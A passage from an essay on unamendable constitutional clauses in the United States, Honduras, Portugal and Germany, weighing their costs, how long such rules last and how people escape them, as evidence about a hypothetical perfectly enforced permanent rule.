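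The population gap between the largest and smallest states has since widened. Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware in 1790, according to *The hidden biases at play in the U.S. Senate*. In 2020, California had 39,538,223 people and Wyoming had 576,851, a ratio of more than 68 to 1 (Census Bureau, 2021). But the smaller half of the states, which elects half of the Senate, has 18% of the population, compared with about 20% in 1790, according to Gigafact's *Is half of the Senate elected by 18% of the population?* (2020).

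The clause itself may make no difference. An ordinary amendment already needs the approval of 38 of the 50 states, so the 13 smallest, with about 4% of the population, could block a plan to give large states more senators. The clause would bind only if at least 38 states agreed on such a plan and a state that would lose its equal vote in the Senate still refused. Richard Albert, a constitutional scholar, argues in *America's Amoral Constitution* that no rule in the document is truly unamendable. For example, the states could first repeal the protection in Article V and then change the Senate with a separate amendment. But Albert thinks the Constitution may be the hardest in the world to amend. In *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, he notes that reformers have proposed thousands of amendments in the last half-century, all of which failed.

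Equal Senate votes for each state could also affect how Congress spends money. *Legislative Representation, Bargaining Power and The Distribution of Federal Funds* (Knight, 2008) describes two ways this can happen. Small states have more seats, relative to their population, on the committees that write spending proposals. Their votes are also cheaper to win. Giving everyone in Wyoming $100 costs $58 million, while doing the same in California costs $4 billion, but either state brings a coalition two Senate votes.

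Frances Lee's *Representation and public policy* (1998) found that over-represented states got more federal money per person, especially from programmes that allocate funds by formula. Other estimates are much larger. In 1995, Atlas and colleagues put the gap between Wyoming and California at $1,148 per person in 1990, about a third of all federal spending in Wyoming. They calculated that California would have received another $25 billion if its number of senators had been proportional to its population.

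Larcinese, Rizzo and Testa object in *Why Do Small States Receive More Federal Money?* that such estimates confuse a state's size with its growth. Researchers usually measure over-representation by senators per person, which is two divided by the population. Suppose a state's population grows by 3% a year but its federal money grows by only 1%, because budgets are slow to adjust. After ten years, the state has 26% fewer senators per person and gets 18% less money per person. A statistical model that follows the state over time will find a correlation between the two, even if its senators had no effect on its funding.

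Larcinese and colleagues tested this on spending in the 48 contiguous states from 1978 to 2002. With the usual method, the Senate appeared to have its strongest effect on payments such as Social Security, which politicians can hardly direct to particular states, and no effect on defence. The effect vanished when they compared large and small states. Once they separated size from growth, the advantage of small states shrank, and some evidence of it remained only in defence spending. The five fastest-growing states lost between 1.3% and 5% of their federal money because budgets lagged behind their growth.

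Pandemic aid is a better test in one way, because Congress wrote the relief packages quickly and relied less on old budgets. Clemens and Veuger (2021), in *Politics and the Distribution of Federal Funds*, found that one more member of Congress per million residents predicted another $670 per person in aid to state and local governments across four packages. Wyoming had 5.2 members per million residents and California 1.4, so the predicted difference is about $2,550 per person. Part of the reason is that one package guaranteed every state at least $1.25 billion, or about $2,170 per Wyoming resident.

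The money that small states gained still did some good. *Federal Fiscal Aid to State and Local Governments and COVID-19 Mortality* found that aid reduced deaths, and that each extra member of Congress per million residents predicted about 7,750 more vaccinations per 100,000 people. The country loses only the difference between the good the money did in small states and the good it would have done elsewhere. Federal spending was about $1.25 trillion in 1990, so the $25 billion that California missed was 2% of it. If a dollar did nine tenths as much good in small states as it would have done in California, the loss was 0.2% of what the budget could have achieved. Including the other large states would raise this figure, but probably not above 1%, even on the highest estimates.

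Senators also vote on matters that can't be measured in money. Johnson and Miller recalculated 804 important Senate votes from 1961 to 2019, giving senators from larger states more weight, though still less than their populations would justify. They found that giving every state equal votes shifts policy towards what Republicans want. Whether that is a loss depends on one's politics, but the result shows that a clause can cost little money and still greatly affect who governs.

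### A term limit in Honduras

The Honduran constitution of 1982, written after a period of military rule, limited presidents to one term and made that limit unamendable. Under Article 239, an official who proposed changing it would lose office immediately.

In 2009, President Manuel Zelaya tried to hold a poll on whether Hondurans should vote on calling an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents said he wanted to stay in power. In June, soldiers seized him and flew him to Costa Rica. Defenders of the coup cited Article 239, which contains the presidential term limit. Zelaya's term was due to end a few months later, before any new assembly could have met, so the term limit was in little immediate danger.

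Six years later, on 22 April 2015, the Honduran Supreme Court unanimously set aside the ban on presidential re-election (Marsteintredet, *The Honduran Supreme Court Renders Inapplicable Unamendable Constitutional Provisions*). Legislators from the governing National Party had challenged the rules against promoting re-election, and Rafael Callejas, a former president from the same party, had challenged the ban itself. The claimants argued that the ban violated rights in international treaties that Honduras had signed. The ruling took Honduras from unusually strict presidential term limits to none (Landau 2015, *Honduras*).

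The court presented the decision as removing a provision bound up with the coup. *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits* accepts that the ban on discussing changes was peculiar, but argues that even if the ban threatened democracy, this was no reason to strike down the term limit as well. Landau, Dixon and Roznai (2019), in *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution?*, treat the case as an extension of an existing doctrine. Courts in many countries had struck down amendments that conflicted with a constitution's basic principles, and the Honduran judges went further by striking down part of the original constitution.

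World Politics Review's *Term-Limit Ruling Is Another Nail in the Coffin of Honduran Democracy* warned that the ruling cleared the way for President Juan Orlando Hernández to stay in power. He had led Congress in 2012, when it replaced four of the five judges in the constitutional chamber. He ran again in November 2017. Headlines on ConstitutionNet, a site that follows constitutional reform, reported that by early December the result was disputed, people had died in violence and the government had suspended constitutional rights.

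The clause therefore had its largest effect on a president who proposed a vote but did not affect one whose allies could persuade the court. In the earlier model of binding rules, well-meaning people obey a permanent rule and people with worse values sometimes break it. The Honduran case suggests that a rigid rule can also cause harm, because the clause gave the president's opponents a legal excuse for a coup.

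### Nationalized companies in Portugal

In April 1974, a revolution ended almost five decades of dictatorship in Portugal. The governments that followed nationalized the banks, the insurers and much of heavy industry. The 1976 constitution declared these nationalizations irreversible and listed collective ownership of the main means of production among the principles that later amendments had to respect.

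Portugal's constitutional declaration that nationalizations were irreversible lasted 13 years. Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, and in 1988 its parliament passed a law that let the government sell up to 49% of a nationalized company. The state kept control, so no nationalization was strictly reversed. In 1989, the two largest parties together had the two thirds of the votes needed for an amendment. They removed the declaration and rewrote the list of principles that amendments were supposed to respect, and no court stopped them.

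The clause's cost is hard to estimate because Portugal needed two rescues from the International Monetary Fund in those years, and its governments might have kept many of the companies anyway. If the clause held growth down from 3% to 2% a year, the economy was 12% smaller in 1989 than it would otherwise have been.

If nobody had been able to remove the clause, its wording would have mattered a great deal. The nationalizations covered particular companies. If these made up 20% of the economy and never grew again, while everything else grew by 3% a year, they would be 1.3% of the economy after a century, and the clause would hardly matter. But collective ownership of "the main means of production" would apply to whichever industries became the main ones, including some nobody had heard of in 1976.

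### Dignity and democracy in Germany

Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, adopted in 1949, forbids amendments that would affect human dignity, the democratic and social federal state or the division of the country into states. Its drafters had seen the Weimar Republic collapse. In March 1933, the Reichstag had voted, by the two-thirds majority that the constitution required, to let Hitler's government make laws without it.

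Germany has amended the Basic Law more than 60 times, and the Federal Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3). It came close in 1970, when three of the eight judges wanted to reject an amendment that let the state monitor people's communications without letting them challenge the surveillance in court. So the clause has left politicians free to make almost every reform they wanted.

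Germany's permanent guarantee of human dignity might have a cost in cases like one its Federal Constitutional Court decided in 2006. The court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner about to be used as a weapon. The judges held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would violate the passengers' dignity. If the judges are right, no majority can amend the constitution to permit it. Suppose the chance of such an attack were 1 in 1,000 per year, and shooting down the plane would save 10,000 people on balance. The ruling would then lead to ten expected deaths a year. These figures are invented, and Germany has never faced this situation. Someone who thinks the state may never kill innocent people to save others would not count these deaths against the ruling.

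In its 2009 ruling on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the Basic Law doesn't allow Germany to dissolve itself into a European federal state unless its people first adopt a new constitution. If a federal Europe would be much better than the present Union, the unamendable clause makes that future harder to reach. But no German government has seriously tried to create one, and by its own terms the Basic Law will lapse if the people freely adopt another constitution.

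The observed cost is therefore close to zero. The observed benefit is also close to zero, because no government since 1949 has had both the wish and the votes to abolish democracy. An eternity clause probably would not have saved the Weimar Republic. The police had arrested many Communist deputies before the vote in 1933, and a rule about amendments would probably not have deterred a government willing to do that.

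### How long rigid rules last

An unamendable clause ends when people replace the whole constitution, unless they copy it into the new one. In Leviton's interview *Made to Be Broken*, Albert cites figures from Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton showing that constitutions have lasted 19 years on average, and 43 years in democracies.

Albert's example of an early unamendable constitution is the one John Locke wrote for Carolina in 1669. It was meant to last forever and secure a feudal order in the colony. It didn't last, and nearly everyone who would have lived under it was better off as a result.

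If a democracy's constitution were equally likely to be replaced in any year, an average lifespan of 43 years would mean a yearly chance of 1 in 43. A constitution would then have about a 10% chance of lasting a century and a 1 in 17 billion chance of lasting 1,000 years. This is too simple, because a few constitutions, such as the American one, last far longer than the rest, but it gives a sense of how far constitutions are from providing a permanent floor. A 99% chance of lasting a billion years would require a yearly risk of about 1 in 100 billion, which is 2 billion times lower than 1 in 43.

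Making a rule harder to change may shorten its life. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions that are easier to amend generally last longer, though very flexible ones face a higher risk of replacement. People who can amend a constitution have less reason to replace it. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, doubts the exception for very flexible constitutions. He points out that Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton measured flexibility by how often people amended a constitution, and included dictatorships, where a constitution may not restrain anyone.

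Among the democratic constitutions that Tsebelis studied, nine have lasted more than a century. Three are rigid (those of the United States, Canada and Austria) and six are flexible, including those of Norway, the Netherlands and Britain. He doesn't treat this as proof, since his data include only constitutions still in force in 2013.

Researchers also disagree about whether formal rules prevent amendments. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton compared 790 past and present constitutions and found that the difficulty of the formal procedure had no statistically significant effect on how often a constitution was amended. A better predictor was a country's "amendment culture", its general attitude towards changing the constitution, which they measured by how often its previous constitution had been amended.

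Tsebelis thinks this measure is circular, because it predicts a country's amendment rate from its earlier rate, and so hides the effect of the rules. He built an index of constitutional rigidity for 94 democracies that counts all the institutions and majorities an amendment needs. He also asked experts on each country to sort its amendments into three classes, from insignificant to transformative.

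His main point is that a rigid constitution makes amendments rare, while a flexible one only permits them, and politicians may not want any. An ordinary regression estimates changes in the average and misses part of this pattern, so he used a model that also estimates changes in the spread. If rigidity made no difference, a pattern as strong as the one he found would appear less than 1% of the time for all amendments, and less than 0.1% of the time for the more important ones.

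This is the better evidence on whether strict procedures reduce important amendments in democracies. It doesn't show that strict procedures keep a rule in effect, since judges and governments can change what a rule does without changing its words. In earlier work that used a cruder measure of rigidity, Tsebelis also found that countries amend longer constitutions more often than their rigidity would predict. If the same is true of permanent floors, a short list of guarantees should last better than a long one.

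### Ways out

Rigid rules move power towards courts, because judges have more freedom when legislators can't easily overrule them by amending the law. An unamendable clause leaves almost nobody who can correct a mistaken ruling. Tsebelis cites a study of Italy from 1956 to 1992, which found that the constitutional court challenged laws more often when the parties would have found it harder to agree on an amendment. The political scientist Michael Hein has collected 153 rulings by European courts between 1945 and 2016 on whether amendments were constitutional. He asks whether such rulings protect democracy or take decisions away from voters, and compares, among other things, how political the appointment of judges was. In Honduras, judicial appointments probably mattered more than the constitution's text.

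People have escaped rigid rules through the courts, but also through coups, new constitutions, laws that respect the wording but defeat the purpose, and amendments to the list of unamendable provisions. A perfectly enforced rule, such as the one Forethought wants its guardians to uphold, would prevent all of these escapes. National constitutions are therefore a poor guide to how much future value would be lost under such a rule, because people usually get rid of the worst rules.

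Suppose a bad rule reduces the value of every year by a fraction c, and people escape from it after E years out of a future that lasts T years. If every year is equally valuable, the loss is

L = c × E / T

If a rule halves the value of each year it lasts and people escape it after 13 years, a future of 10 billion years loses less than one part in a billion of its value. With perfect enforcement, E equals T and the loss is 50%. The same formula applies to the benefits of a good rule, so a term limit that protects a country for 33 years adds almost nothing to the value of its next 10 billion years.

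Selection effects make the evidence harder to interpret. Countries often write unamendable clauses after a disaster, as Germany, Honduras and Portugal did after dictatorships. If such countries later have more or fewer coups than others, the cause may be their history or people's memories of it rather than the clauses. Drafters also tend to protect things that almost everyone supports. Italy's constitution forbids any amendment that would bring back the monarchy, but few Italians want to. A clause like that appears to succeed with little sacrifice because it rarely blocks a change people want.

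The record is also very short. If Roznai's 742 constitutions had each lasted 19 years, they would amount to about 14,000 years of experience. Even if no clause had failed, statisticians could conclude only that the yearly risk of failure was probably below about 1 in 4,700. That limit is 20 million times higher than the yearly risk of 1 in 100 billion that a billion-year guarantee needs. Many clauses did fail.

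### Status and quantity

The clauses differ in how well they suit changing conditions. Some protect a status, such as being a citizen with equal dignity or living in a democracy, while others fix an amount or a policy, such as two senators per state, one term per president or state ownership of the banks.

| Clause | What it fixes | Years in force | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, equal votes in the Senate | Votes per state | 237 so far | The largest state went from about 13 to 68 times the population of the smallest |
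| Germany, dignity and democracy | Status of people and form of government | 77 so far | Courts interpreted it, but never used it to strike down an amendment |
| Honduras, one presidential term | Number of terms | 33 | The Supreme Court set it aside |
| Portugal, nationalizations | Economic policy | 13 | Parliament amended it |

Four cases can't establish a rule, and the Senate clause, which fixes a number, has lasted longest. But there is a reason to expect fixed amounts to do worse. The burden of a status rule depends mainly on how people treat each other, which doesn't have to change as they grow richer or more numerous, whereas the effect of a fixed amount depends on surrounding conditions, as with Illinois's 3% pension increases.

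A rule can also appear to guarantee a status but in practice fix an amount. Giving every state equal votes treats the states as equals, but it fixes the ratio of their votes at one to one while their populations diverge. The population ratio between the largest and smallest US states has grown by about 0.7% a year since 1790, and would reach about 90,000 to 1 if this continued for another thousand years. An assembly that gave every star system an equal vote would have the same problem. If two systems started with equal populations and one grew 0.1 percentage points a year faster, it would be about 22,000 times as large as the other after 10,000 years.

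Rules about terms of office fall in between. A limit of one term per president sets a number, but its purpose is to stop anyone from ruling for life. Hondurans could have allowed two terms and kept that protection. The clause made both the number and the purpose unamendable, so when the court struck down the whole clause, no limit remained.

A permanent floor made only of status rules would avoid these problems, but it would depend heavily on who wrote it and whom they counted as having the status. Besides protecting the states' equal votes in the Senate, Article V as written in 1787 barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. That protection was temporary, and Congress banned these imports from 1 January 1808, the first day it could.

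The next attempt, in March 1861, had no expiry date. Hoping to keep the slave states in the union, two thirds of each house of Congress approved an amendment that would have forbidden any later amendment giving Congress power over slavery in the states. Only a few states ratified it before the Civil War made it pointless. If enough states had ratified it, and if something had enforced it as reliably as Forethought wants its guardians to enforce their rules, the Thirteenth Amendment could not have abolished slavery in 1865.
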